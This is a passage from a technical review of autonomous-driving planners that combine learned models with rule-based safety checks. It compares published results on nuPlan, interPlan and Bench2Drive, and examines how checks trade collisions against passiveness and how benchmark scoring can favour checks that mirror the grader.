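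Le Large and colleagues inspected all 16 collisions that still happened with their check in place. They judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them, because the scene began with a crash under way or contained false detections. In two more, the other road user was at fault. The remaining four came from noisy perception and from the check's assumption that all road users keep a constant velocity.

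PDM-Closed makes the same assumption when it plans, so one wrong forecast can cause errors in both the proposer and the checker. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous plan in one scene in 1,000, and the check misses one dangerous plan in 20. If the errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through in one scene in 20,000. If both errors always have the same cause, one gets through in every 1,000 scenes, and the check adds nothing. A check that relies on the same forecasts as the planner is therefore not independent, even if its code is separate.

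### Why checks make cars too cautious

The fallback layer raised SafetyNet's passiveness by 29.5 per cent. Vitelli and colleagues call this a "necessary trade-off" for fewer collisions and close calls, though they also hope to make the layer less conservative. The trade-off was clearly good for that planner, which had 63 more episodes of slow driving per 1,000 miles but 87 fewer collisions. It would look worse for a planner that rarely crashed.

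Excess caution can stop a car from doing its job. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that could not find a safe enough gap to merge onto a moderately busy motorway and took the exit instead. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) also notes that emergency braking, a common fallback, can be hazardous in dense traffic.

According to Kim and colleagues, part of the problem is that a typical filter accepts a plan only if the car could follow it for a time $T_S$ and then carry out the fallback safely. In model predictive shielding, $T_S$ is a single update, such as 0.05 seconds. Such a filter can therefore reject a safe plan because the fallback is about to become unavailable.

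In their motorway simulation, the ego vehicle is in a clear lane, and its fallback is to move to an empty lane further across. Another vehicle approaches in the lane between them and could soon block that move. The filter therefore makes the ego vehicle change lanes while it still can, although staying in its lane would have been safe.

A method called gatekeeper tries many values of $T_S$, here up to six seconds, and keeps the plan if any of them leads to a safe fallback. It left the original plan in control 100 per cent of the time, compared with 67.5 per cent for model predictive shielding and 60.8 per cent for a third filter, which applies a barrier function to the fallback manoeuvre. In another test, a robot shared a corridor with a faster obstacle and could hide in a side pocket. Only gatekeeper let the robot reach its goal, while the other two filters kept sending it back to the pocket.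 These results are averages over five simulated trials each, with simple obstacles. On a real road, looking six seconds ahead would require a good forecast over that period.

Adding a second planner also reduces the need for emergency stops. In the combined system of Le Large and colleagues, at least one of the two planners failed the check in 0.70 per cent of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12 per cent. In most of the steps where one plan failed, the car could therefore follow the other.

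A program outside the planner can even make the car less hesitant. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, left a learned planner called VAD unchanged and refined its trajectories, weighing progress along the route against conflicts with other road users. If no refined trajectory is acceptable, the car follows the centreline of its route. On Bench2Drive, average route completion rose from 55.7 to 71.5 per cent, while collisions fell from 117 to 97. The method improved a weak planner, but 97 collisions are still too many to call it safe.

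### Choosing among learned candidates

Another Woven Planet team objected to SafetyNet's hand-written substitutes. Pini, Perone and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Real-World Autonomous Driving by Learning to Predict and Plan*, argue that these substitutes don't improve with more data, so they cap what the whole system can do. Their network, SafePathNet, proposes ten trajectories for the ego vehicle, each with a probability, and also forecasts the other road users. A short program then picks the candidate with the lowest cost:

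$$c_i=-p_i-\alpha\,\bar t_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the candidate's probability, $\bar t_i$ is the time step of its first predicted collision, and $\alpha$ sets how much a later collision is worth.

Suppose the network's most probable plan has a probability of 0.6 but leads to a collision at step 15. A slower plan has a probability of 0.1 and no collision in the 30-step forecast, so we set its $\bar t_i$ to 30. With $\alpha=0.1$, the costs are −2.1 and −3.1, and the car takes the slower plan. With $\alpha=0.01$, they are −0.75 and −0.40, and the car takes the plan that ends in a collision. This check only ranks plans, whereas SafetyNet's layer rejects any plan that fails a test.

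Pini and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary learned planner and with SafetyNet's layer. They used their own version of the layer because they didn't have the original.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Contacts | Close calls | Discomfort braking | Passiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 71 | 116 | 45 | 85 |
| With a fallback layer | 42 | 75 | 284 | 737 |
| SafePathNet | 44 | 87 | 69 | 133 |

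The two safety methods were about equally good at avoiding contact, since the 95 per cent intervals for 42 and 44 overlap almost completely, but SafePathNet drove much less timidly. However, the comparison may be unfair to SafetyNet. Its fallback layer greatly reduced discomfort braking in the original tests but increased it sixfold in this version. The planner here was already smoother, so the layer had less jerky driving to remove, but a less refined fallback could also explain the difference.

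The selection step needs varied candidates. In a simpler simulator, it cut contacts, close calls and other significant events from 300 to 183 per 1,000 miles when the network proposed ten plans. When the network proposed only one, there was nothing to choose between, and the rate was 298. Replaying the human drivers' own paths produced close to 100 events per 1,000 miles, because errors in the recorded positions made vehicles appear to overlap. The selection step could therefore have prevented only about 200 of the 300 events, and it prevented more than half of those.

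Pini and colleagues acknowledge that the ten candidates may not include a safe one. If none is safe, the program favours plans that collide later, because a better plan may appear before the collision. The network that proposes the plans also supplies the forecasts used to check them, so the plans and forecasts are more likely to share errors than in SafetyNet, which has a separate prediction module.

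### Correcting a trajectory instead of rejecting it

A program can also repair a trajectory. Ku and Lyu tested this on a diffusion planner, a network that starts from a random trajectory and refines it over several steps. Their filter keeps the planned steering and changes the speed wherever the car would approach another vehicle too fast. They tried applying it only to the finished plan, and also tried applying it after every refinement step so that the network could adapt to the corrections.

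The comparison used 68 nuPlan scenes, chosen because the unmodified planner had collided in all of them. Correcting the finished plan cut the collision rate to 16.9 per cent, and correcting it at every step cut it to 10.3 per cent. This supports the argument for putting rules inside the model, but the repeated corrections made planning five times slower, at about two plans a second. Correcting only the finished plan removed most of the collisions and made planning 1.5 times slower. When the filter considered every nearby vehicle instead of only those the car might hit, the driving score fell from 0.59 to 0.47, and the collision rate was no lower.

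*Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MaDE, a program that attaches to a finished predictor and corrects its forecasts of other vehicles one step at a time. MaDE infers the steering and acceleration that would explain each step, then recalculates the vehicle's next state from those commands, using a simple model of a car's motion plus a learned correction. If the result breaks a limit on speed, heading, steering or acceleration, MaDE adjusts the commands and recalculates, up to 50 times.

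MaDE was tested on the output of three types of predictor, using inD, a set of drone recordings of German junctions. It cut the residual, a measure of how far each predicted step departs from the standard motion model, from about 0.17 to 0.007. The share of steps that broke a limit fell from 5.0 to 1.0 per cent.

The correction made the predictions much less accurate. The average displacement error rose by a factor of 1.57 to 1.83, and the error at three seconds rose from about 1.7 m to 3.0 m. MaDE's predictors had not been trained with its limits. Baden and colleagues trained their kinematic layer together with their predictor, and the layer raised the average error by 28 per cent, although they used different data and a different error measure.

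Some of the correction may also be unnecessary. The recorded vehicles have a residual of 0.040, so MaDE's forecasts fit the simple motion model better than real driving does. A conventional smoothing method reduced the residual to about 0.028 and raised the final error by only 5 to 7 per cent, but its output broke the limits more often than the raw forecasts did.

MaDE's output always agrees with its motion model, but part of that model is learned and may not match the real vehicle. Yu and colleagues write that the method "should not be read as a safety certificate" for a deployed system. MaDE also does not guarantee that its output stays within the limits. In about 1 per cent of corrections, the program used all 50 attempts and still broke a limit. After such a failure, the next step starts outside the limits, because MaDE never changes the state from which a step begins. There may then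 be no command that brings the vehicle back within the limits in one step.

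## The case for relying on rules more when a scene is unfamiliar

MaDE applies the same limits to every forecast, whether the predictor has trained on thousands of similar scenes or on none. For most of the penalties, layers and checks described so far, engineers likewise set a rule's strength once and use it for every scene.

The objection to giving rules a fixed weight is that a learned model's reliability varies from scene to scene. On streets like those in its training data, the model has learned things that no rulebook contains, such as how far local drivers edge forward before turning across traffic, and a strict rule may only make its output worse. On very different streets, its output can be erratic, while a rule against leaving the road still works just as well. A fixed weight therefore gives rules too much influence on familiar streets and too little on unfamiliar ones. It would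 be better to let the weight depend on how much relevant experience the model has.

### Judging predictors by their recent forecasts

A simple sign of trouble is that a model's latest forecasts were wrong. Veer, Sharma and Pavone (2023), in *Multi-Predictor Fusion*, combined a learned predictor, Trajectron++, with a rule-based one. The rule-based predictor assumes that a driver avoids collisions first, then follows the nearest lane, then keeps to the speed limit. For each vehicle, the program starts by trusting both predictors equally. Every half second it compares their previous forecasts with where the vehicle went, and updates its trust $b$ in the learned predictor:

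$$b\leftarrow 0.9\,\frac{\alpha^{0.1}}{1+\alpha^{0.1}}+0.1\times0.5,\qquad \alpha=L\,\frac{b}{1-b}$$

$L$ is how many times better the learned predictor fitted the latest movement than the other predictor did. The program then draws 20 forecasts from the two predictors in proportion to the weight it gives each.

On a small version of nuPlan, the closest of the 20 forecasts from a predictor combining rules with Trajectron++ was off by 0.54 m on average, against 0.87 m for Trajectron++ alone and 0.96 m for the rules alone. The rule-based predictor was usually very accurate but failed badly when it picked the wrong lane, and the learned forecasts often covered those cases. Averaged over all 20 forecasts, the error was lowest for the rules alone, at 1.66 m, compared with 1.95 m for the combination and 2.38 m for Trajectron++.

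It is less clear that shifting trust caused the improvement. If the learned predictor fits ten times better, trust in it rises only from 50 to 55 per cent, and levels off at about 56 per cent even if this happens repeatedly. Average trust in the rule-based predictor was 53 or 54 per cent on all three datasets. The combination did better than a hard switch between the predictors, but Veer and colleagues do not compare it with a fixed 50/50 mix, which might have done almost as well.

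The method also adjusts only after a forecast has proved wrong. This works for other vehicles because their actual movements soon show which forecast was better. A planner gets no such feedback, because the car follows whatever plan it proposes, so it has to determine from the scene itself whether its training applies.

### How RuleFuser weighs rules against experience

*RuleFuser* (Patrikar, Veer and colleagues, 2024) expresses both rules and experience as counts, which puts them on the same scale. The program first generates a set of candidate trajectories, which are smooth curves from the car's current state to different positions three seconds ahead.

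A rule-based planner scores every candidate on seven rules, written in signal temporal logic and listed here from most to least important:

1. avoid collisions;
2. stay within the drivable area;
3. obey traffic lights;
4. obey the speed limit;
5. keep moving forward;
6. stay near the planned route;
7. stay aligned with the planned route.

In Veer and colleagues' formula for their four-rule version, each rule has more than twice the weight of the one below it, so keeping a higher rule counts for more than keeping all the lower ones together. For example, a car may break the speed limit to avoid a collision, because avoiding collisions ranks higher.

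The scores $R_k$ then become prior counts:

$$\beta_k=N_{\text{prior}}\,\frac{\exp(R_k/\zeta)}{\sum_j\exp(R_j/\zeta)}$$

The temperature $\zeta$ sets how strongly the counts favour the best-scoring candidates, and $N_{\text{prior}}$ is the total number of counts the rules can assign.

A neural network estimates how much support the training data give each candidate. It converts the scene and the candidate into a point $z_k$ in a learned space, and a component called a normalizing flow estimates how densely the training examples fill the space around that point:

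$$n_k=N\,p(z_k)$$

$N$ is the size of the training set. A probability density always integrates to 1, so the network can raise the density around the training examples only by lowering it elsewhere. Unfamiliar scenes should therefore get little evidence, even though the network never trains on examples marked as unfamiliar.

Finally, the program adds the two sets of counts, and the car takes the candidate with the largest share:

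$$q_k=\frac{\beta_k+n_k}{\sum_j(\beta_j+n_j)}$$

Suppose a van has stopped partly in the ego vehicle's lane, and there are three candidate actions. The rules have 100 counts, which strongly favour slowing down behind the van. But 80 per cent of the network's evidence is for driving past, because that is what drivers did in its training data.

| Candidate | Rule counts | Evidence, unfamiliar scene | Total | Evidence, familiar scene | Total |
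|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive past | 10 | 16 | 26 | 800 | 810 |
| Slow down behind the van | 70 | 3 | 73 | 150 | 220 |
| Stop at once | 20 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 70 |

With 20 counts of evidence in total, slowing down ranks first, at 61 per cent. With 1,000, driving past ranks first, at 74 per cent, although the network's preferences have not changed. The switch happens at about 92 counts. Doubling $N_{\text{prior}}$ would double that threshold, so engineers can make the planner more cautious without retraining the network.

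Even when evidence is low, the rules do not fully determine what the car does. They score the original candidates, but the network also predicts a small correction to each one, and the car follows the corrected version.

### Training in one city and driving in another

Patrikar and colleagues trained planners on nuPlan recordings from one city and tested them in another. The two cities, Boston and Singapore, differ in road layout and traffic density, and people drive on the left in Singapore. The imitation planner used the same network as RuleFuser but without the rules. For RuleFuser, the researchers tried 15 values of $N_{\text{prior}}$ and kept the one that was safest on validation data from the training city.

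| Training and test city | Planner | Collisions | Left the road | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, then Singapore | Imitation | 0.59% | 0.45% | 0.76 m |
| | Rules | 0.36% | 0.01% | 1.08 m |
| | RuleFuser | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.96 m |
| Singapore, then Boston | Imitation | 1.05% | 0.15% | 0.57 m |
| | Rules | 1.12% | 0.03% | 1.04 m |
| | RuleFuser | 0.90% | 0.03% | 0.85 m |

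In Singapore, the mix and the rules alone were both much safer than imitation. The gap between 0.36 and 0.34 per cent is two plans in 10,000. Patrikar and colleagues also point out that RuleFuser, trained in Boston, had a better overall safety score in Singapore than an imitation planner trained there (0.23 against 0.31, where lower is safer). The rules alone, which had no training, scored 0.25.

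The Boston result is better evidence for mixing, because RuleFuser had fewer collisions than either of its parts. The rules did worst there because their planner predicts that every other vehicle will hold its current speed. If the ego vehicle is waiting at a light with a stationary car 3 m behind it, the planner predicts that the car will stay still, so creeping forward 3 m in three seconds looks safe. But if the car behind accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it covers 6.75 m in that time and hits the ego vehicle. Patrikar and colleagues show a rear-end collision of this type. Such errors also have more chances to occur in Boston, where scenes average 11.3 neighbouring vehicles, against 3.2 in Singapore.

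Some of these collisions might not happen on a real road, because the test is open-loop and covers only three seconds. The other drivers are recorded, so they cannot brake for an ego vehicle that pulls away slowly.

The most direct test of the argument against fixed weights compares RuleFuser with a planner that always gives the rules the same share. Patrikar and colleagues varied that share, and varied $N_{\text{prior}}$ for RuleFuser, on combined test data from both cities. RuleFuser offered a better trade-off between safety and resemblance to human driving, which supports using evidence to set the weights. On familiar streets, however, the rules still had enough influence to make RuleFuser much less accurate than imitation. When trained and tested in Boston, RuleFuser had an average error of 0.70 m, against 0.41 m for imitation, while the collision rates were almost equal (0.74 and 0.76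 per cent).

A version that forecasts other vehicles gave the rules less influence. When trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, it had 0.51 per cent of its top forecasts leave the road, compared with 0.90 per cent for the network alone and 0.01 per cent for the rules. Its average error was 0.92 m, close to the network's 0.88 m and well below the rules' 1.21 m.

### Detecting unfamiliar scenes

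RuleFuser works only if evidence falls when the network becomes unreliable. When the planner trained in Boston was tested in Singapore, total evidence fell by about two thirds. When the one trained in Singapore was tested in Boston, it fell by only a fifth, although the share of scenes in which the imitation planner picked the right candidate dropped from 67 to 45 per cent. A fall of a fifth looks small beside that loss of accuracy, even though, as Patrikar and colleagues note, evidence should not vanish in a new city because many scenes there, such as following a straight lane, are familiar.

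Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, warn that predictors often fail in unfamiliar conditions while their forecasts still look plausible and their reported uncertainty does not rise. They instead monitor the forecast errors, using a statistical test for lasting changes with proven limits on false alarms and delay. Like multi-predictor fusion, this method needs some bad forecasts before it can raise an alarm.

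Rules can also fill gaps in experience without a detector. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) trained predictors in two stages. A network first learned which of 415 candidate trajectories obeyed rules about road boundaries, red lights, right of way and pedestrian crossings. It then trained on recordings, with a penalty for moving its parameters away from the values it had learned from the rules. The parameters stay close to those values unless there are enough recordings to outweigh the penalty.

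The gains were larger where the model had less relevant training data. One of the predictors was trained in either Boston or Singapore and tested in both. Adding the rule stage reduced its average error by 8 to 11 cm in the training city and by 17 to 19 cm in the other city. When it was trained on data from both cities, the gain was 22 cm with all the data and 31 cm with a tenth of it. These gains are modest compared with six-second errors of more than 4 m, and the tests were open-loop.

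### Closed-loop planners that choose by score or risk

Patrikar and colleagues left closed-loop tests to future work. Several later planners have combined rules and learning in closed loop, but they choose between the two by a plan's score or risk, and one of them reverses the roles that RuleFuser gives to rules and learning. Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAH-Drive* that simple rules can describe routine driving, while rare situations need the variety of plans a learned model can propose. They paired the rule-based PDM-Closed with a learned diffusion planner, which was in control for 6.7 per cent of a routine junction crossing and 43.3 per cent of a scene that required overtaking an illegally parked vehicle.

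On interPlan, a set of difficult scenes built on nuPlan, SAH-Drive scored 64, against 40 for its rule-based part and 62 for its learned part. SAH-Drive and RuleFuser use rules for different jobs, so this result is weaker evidence against RuleFuser than it looks. PDM-Closed keeps within a metre of its lane's centreline, so it cannot steer around a crash that blocks the lane. RuleFuser uses rules only to judge candidates, which can go anywhere the curves reach. SAH-Drive also uses a hand-written score to compare the plans from both of its planners, so it still relies on rules to judge plans when the learned planner takes over. *RAD-LAD* (2026) attributes part of PDM-Closed's weakness in rare scenes to its fixed design, and presents a more flexible rule-based planner that does significantly better.

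Mosaic, the combined system of Le Large and colleagues, also chooses plans by score and doesn't measure how familiar a scene is. Combining planners still helped more in unusual scenes. With the same collision check in every version, combining PDM-Closed with the FlowDrive-based planner raised the score on ordinary nuPlan scenes from 93.4 for the better planner alone to 94.2, and on interPlan's unusual scenes from 44.1 to 54.1. Over a third of the interPlan gain came from ten scenes with crashed cars, where each planner alone scored zero and the combination averaged 29.8.

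These scores probably overstate the hybrid planners' ability somewhat. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) points out that planners on nuPlan receive exact information about their surroundings, and that PDM-Closed chooses plans with a function very similar to the benchmark's own score. Mosaic and SAH-Drive use similar functions. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), which makes the simulated traffic react more realistically, the rule-based and hybrid planners both scored lower than in the original test.

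Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, argue against using unfamiliarity to decide when to switch planners. A network can drive well in a new situation and badly in a familiar one, so they measure the risk of its plan directly. Their program adds up the risk from nearby road users, lane markings, junctions and the road edge, and adjusts it for context. For example, an approaching ambulance removes the ego vehicle's right of way. If the risk at any point along the plan exceeds a threshold, a rule-aware planner takes over.

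They tested this in CARLA with 160 variations of a car or ambulance running a red light. The learned planner TransFuser++ hit the other vehicle in 48 of them. With the switch, that fell to 5, but the rule-aware planner steered into trees or fences in 7 others because it planned turns too sharp for the car to follow. A newer learned model with no rule-based backup had 8 collisions in total. The switch helped the older model, but updating the network did at least as well. The program also ran slower than real time and took some of its information directly from the simulator. The researchers didn't test a switch based on unfamiliarity, so their results don't show which signal is better.

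### Limiting how far learning can move a risk score

A system can also avoid deciding when to trust a model by limiting the model's influence everywhere. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, do this in FutureRisk, a program that grades a drive after it has happened. It starts with a formula for the time a driver needs to respond to another road user:

$$\tau=t_{\text{react}}+\frac{v_{\text{close}}}{a_{\text{avail}}}+\epsilon$$

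Here $t_{\text{react}}$ is the reaction time, $v_{\text{close}}$ the closing speed, $a_{\text{avail}}$ the available braking and $\epsilon$ an allowance for uncertainty. With a 1 s reaction time, a closing speed of 8 m/s, braking of 4 m/s² and an allowance of 0.5 s, the formula gives a required time of 3.5 s. A network can adjust this time to suit the situation by at most a factor of two, so the typical required time stays between 1.75 and 7 s.

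A second part of the network estimates when a collision or a sharp evasive manoeuvre will occur. The risk is roughly the probability that either happens sooner than the required time. A final learned correction can then adjust the result, again within a limit.

That last limit is loose: it allows a risk of 0.10 to become anything from about 0.015 to 0.45. Luo and colleagues attribute about 70 per cent of each score to the physics formula, but this overstates the formula's role because they compare the size of the final correction with the estimate before it. That estimate already includes the learned event timing, which has no such limit.

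On 1,656 test scenes from DeepAccident, a benchmark of accident scenarios, FutureRisk rated a randomly chosen collision as riskier than a randomly chosen collision-free drive 79 per cent of the time. The best formula-based measure did so 69 per cent of the time, the best purely learned one 66 per cent, and an RSS measure 53 per cent, barely better than chance. Combining the unadjusted formula with the learned event timing gave 73 per cent, so the bounded adjustments add about six points.

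FutureRisk reached 83 per cent on 3,679 scenes from Bench2Drive without further training. This is weaker evidence that it works in unfamiliar conditions, because the same geometric test produced both the collision labels for those scenes and FutureRisk's training target. A purely learned measure did nearly as well, at 82 per cent.

Luo and colleagues also used the score to compare four planners, with only 13 to 15 clips for each. It ranked UniAD as safer than VAD, although UniAD had the higher collision rate. Almost all of the difference came from one clip in which the gap between VAD and another vehicle shrank from 57.8 m to 3.4 m, without a collision in the four seconds tested. FutureRisk gave that drive a risk of 0.975, slightly more than the 0.962 it gave UniAD for a collision in the same scene.

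## Whether a check still helps a model trained on the rules

If training on safety rules worked perfectly, an output check would never find anything to reject. Researchers could measure how far training falls short by training two versions of a planner, one with the rules and one without, then running each with and without a check. Few driving studies report all four results, but many report a planner's score with and without a check. Most of these use nuPlan, so much of the evidence depends on how nuPlan scores a drive.

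### How nuPlan scores a drive

Each simulated drive lasts 15 seconds. Dauner and colleagues give the closed-loop score as

$$\text{CLS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{DDC}\times\text{MP}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+4\,\text{SC}+2\,\text{C}}{16}$$

NC, DAC, TTC and C cover at-fault collisions, leaving the road, time to collision and comfort, as in the later PDM score. The other terms are:

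- DDC (driving direction), which is 0.5 if the car drives more than 2 m into oncoming traffic and 0 if it drives more than 6 m;
- MP (making progress), which is 0 if the car covers less than 20 per cent of the human driver's distance and otherwise 1;
- EP (ego progress), the distance covered as a share of the human driver's;
- SC (speed-limit compliance), which falls with the length and severity of any speeding.

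The benchmark multiplies each score by 100 and averages over all drives. The usual test set, Val14, contains 1,118 scenes of 14 types.

An at-fault crash with a moving road user reduces a drive's score to zero, while an uncomfortable stop lowers it by at most 12.5 points. Lost progress aside, a check that makes the car brake hard will therefore raise the average score if more than one in eight of its stops prevents such a crash.

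### Why PDM-Closed did so well in 2023

PDM-Hybrid combines the rule-based planner PDM-Closed with a network that corrects the later part of each trajectory. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition, but the network made almost no difference to closed-loop driving. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists both PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid at 92.8 on Val14 with replayed traffic. UrbanDriver, an early learned planner, scored 68.6, and the recorded human drives scored 93.5.

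PDM-Closed builds 15 candidate trajectories by combining three paths (the lane's centreline and the lines 1 m to either side of it) with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit. A car-following formula slows each candidate behind other vehicles. The planner then simulates four seconds of each candidate, using a faster copy of nuPlan's controller and vehicle model. It scores the results.

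The scoring function closely follows nuPlan's and uses the same weights. It omits the speed limit, which the candidates already obey, and the minimum-progress test, which requires the human driver's recording. PDM-Closed therefore searches directly for a trajectory that nuPlan will score highly, whereas a planner trained only by imitation does not optimise that score.

### Results with and without a check

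PLUTO and Diffusion Planner are learned planners that many later studies use for comparison. PLUTO learns to imitate human drivers, with penalties during training for collisions and for leaving the road. Diffusion Planner learns from recordings without such penalties. The check added to each planner simulates several trajectories and scores them with rules modelled on those of PDM-Closed. PLUTO's check chooses among the network's 20 highest-confidence trajectories, while Diffusion Planner's check considers both the network's output and shifted copies of it.

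The table below combines results from Zheng and colleagues with results from several other papers. The Val14 results for PLUTO come from *Sequence of Expert* (2025), which improves imitation planners by alternating between them during a drive. The Test14-hard scores without a check come from *FlowDrive* (2025) for Diffusion Planner and from *RAD-LAD* for Flow Planner. Test14-hard consists of scenes chosen because PDM-Closed does badly in them.

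| Planner and test set | Replayed traffic, no check | Replayed traffic, with check | Reactive traffic, no check | Reactive traffic, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameFormer, Val14 | 13.3 | 79.9 | 8.7 | 79.8 |
| PLUTO, Val14 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 89.8 |
| PLUTO, Test14-hard | 70.0 | 80.1 | 59.7 | 76.9 |
| Diffusion Planner, Val14 | 89.9 | 94.3 | 82.8 | 92.9 |
| Diffusion Planner, Test14-hard | 76.0 | 78.9 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
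| Flow Planner, Val14 | not given | not given | 83.3 | 92.4 |

(Zheng and colleagues print 76.9 for PLUTO with its check on Val14 in reactive traffic. That is also its Test14-hard figure, so it is probably a copying error.)

Rule-based post-processing raised every score. GameFormer's post-processing is an optimiser that adjusts the network's trajectory, and GameFormer barely drives without it, so its result mostly reflects the optimiser. For the stronger planners on Val14, the gain was about 4 points in replayed traffic and 9 to 12 in reactive traffic. One likely reason for the larger gain is that simulated drivers behave differently from the recorded ones, which puts an imitation planner in situations unlike its training data. Even the recorded human drives score lower when the traffic reacts, dropping from 93.5 to 80.3.

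Better networks still benefit from a check. Alternating between versions of PLUTO raised its Val14 score in replayed traffic to between 90.0 and 90.9 without a check, and to 94.6 with one. However, *Sequence of Expert* reports that the check increases PLUTO's planning time from 107 to 259 milliseconds.

In ordinary scenes, the rules may contribute most of a combined planner's score. *RAD-LAD* combines a rule-based planner, which scores 92.3 on Val14 with reactive traffic, and a language-based learned planner, which scores 78.4. The combination scores about the same as the rule-based planner alone. The learned part seems to matter more in hard scenes. On Test14-hard with reactive traffic, Diffusion Planner with its check scored 82.0 and PDM-Closed scored 75.2, although the choice of scenes puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage.

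### Separating the training rules from the check

The PLUTO paper also applies its check to PlanTF, a planner trained purely by imitation. This is close to the full comparison, because it tests the same check on a network trained with rule penalties and on one trained without them. The figures below are for Val14 with replayed traffic, and higher is better in every column.

| Planner | Overall score | No at-fault collision | Progress | Comfort |
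|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 85.3 | 94.1 | 89.8 | 93.7 |
| PlanTF with check | 90.0 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 91.1 |
| PLUTO | 89.0 | 96.2 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| PLUTO with check | 93.2 | 98.3 | 93.7 | 91.9 |

The check recovered about half the points that each planner lost to at-fault collisions. It helped PLUTO almost as much as PlanTF, raising their overall scores by 4.2 and 4.7 points respectively, even though PLUTO's training had penalized collisions and leaving the road. PLUTO also has a different network and other training improvements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those penalties.

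Another test added PLUTO's components one at a time, on a separate set of at most 280 scenes. The training penalties raised the collision score from 97.4 to 98.0, and the check later raised it from 97.6 to 98.4. Each change is about two scenes, too few to tell which helped more. The test also didn't include a version with the check but without the penalties.

PLUTO made more progress with its check, which rewards progress and can choose a faster candidate. SafetyNet's fallback layer only steps in when a plan fails, and it made the planner more passive. PLUTO's comfort score fell because the check caused more emergency stops. On the smaller set of scenes, choosing by the rules alone scored 90.6, below the 91.7 for the network's own choice, and a weighted combination of the two scored 93.6.

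PLUTO's penalties are a mild form of training on rules. Jaeger and colleagues trained a planner by reinforcement learning, with rules in its reward. Without a check, it scored 90.6 on Val14 with reactive traffic, slightly above PLUTO with its check. This suggests that strong training on rules can replace much of what a check adds to an imitation planner. The result doesn't show whether a check would also improve the reinforcement-learning planner.

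Some studies leave this question out by design. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) excludes planners that rely heavily on rule-based post-processing, to compare what the networks themselves have learned. That suits its purpose, but a company choosing a system needs to know how the network and the check perform together.

### When the check resembles the grader

The checks added to PLUTO, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner choose trajectories by rules modelled on nuPlan's score. The same score is then used to evaluate the driving, so part of the improvement is circular. A check that picks the candidate with the best predicted score out of 20 will tend to raise the average score, even where the score has little to do with safety.

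The running example shows how the two can diverge. Suppose the human driver spent all 15 seconds at 20 m/s, 45 m behind another car, and so covered 300 m. A planner that copies this scores 100. A planner that drops back smoothly to the RSS distance of 62.6 m covers 17.6 m less, so its progress is 0.94 and its score is

$$100\times\frac{5(1)+5(0.94)+4(1)+2(1)}{16}\approx98.$$

A check built on nuPlan's score would choose the plan with the shorter gap, which would raise the benchmark score. An RSS check with the same settings would reject that plan and lose two points.

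The collision component is harder to inflate in this way, because a check has to predict collisions from forecasts and the simulator then determines whether they happen. The drop in at-fault collisions for PlanTF and PLUTO is therefore better evidence of safety than the rise in their overall scores.

Rule-based planners also do well for reasons other than copying the score. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* tested a textbook planner that chooses trajectories by its own costs. The planner scored 90.0 on Val14 with replayed traffic and 90.4 with reactive traffic, both within 3 points of PDM-Closed. On Test14-hard with reactive traffic, it scored 79.3, compared with 75.2 for PDM-Closed. Its developer tuned the cost weights on 84 training scenes using the official score, so the planner was not fully independent of that score.

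Even a collision count depends on how the grader defines a collision. The same study compared this kind of textbook planner with UniAD's learned planner on nuScenes recordings. The textbook planner collided less often than UniAD's (0.14 against 0.53 per cent) in a test that used the car's true outline at every step. It collided more often (0.75 against 0.28 per cent) in a coarser test, mostly because that test misplaced the car's outline in two scenes where the car was standing still.

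The simulated traffic can also favour a rule-based check. In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the same formula PDM-Closed uses to set its candidates' speeds. This may help explain why rule-based and hybrid planners scored lower in *nuPlan-R*, where learned drivers replace the formula.

A score can also favour the less safe of two checks. On 36 Bench2Drive routes, Hu and colleagues removed the progress term from their program for refining the planner VAD's trajectories. Collisions fell from 10 to 2, and from 3.2 to 0.8 per kilometre, but average route completion fell from 75 to 58 per cent. The driving score dropped from 63.6 to 53.1, so the version with five times as many collisions ranks higher. A car that rarely completes its route is not much use, but a single score doesn't show the trade-off between collisions and route completion.

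A check can lower a planner's score in traffic it wasn't designed for. Zheng and colleagues collected 200 hours of driving by a delivery vehicle that uses cycle lanes, and graded planners on it with nuPlan's metrics. PLUTO scored 87.8 without its check and 83.5 with it, and its collision component fell from 92.7 to 89.0. Diffusion Planner scored 92.1 with no check. Zheng and colleagues attribute PLUTO's weaker results to features tailored to nuPlan. Even under the same grading rules, then, a check that resembles the grader doesn't guarantee a higher score.

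### Training with the filter switched on

If engineers add the check only after the model is trained, the model may keep proposing a forbidden action while the check keeps blocking it, which makes the car jerk back and forth. Engineers call this chattering. They can reduce it by also running the check, or safety filter, during reinforcement learning, so that the model learns what happens when the check blocks an action.

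In theory, this need not reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider a perfect filter, which overrides an action only if it could take the system out of the safe set, the situations from which failure is still avoidable. They prove that if a trained model $\pi$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward in the filtered environment, then

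$$V^{\pi,\phi}(s)\ \ge\ V^{*}_{\text{safe}}(s)-\varepsilon$$

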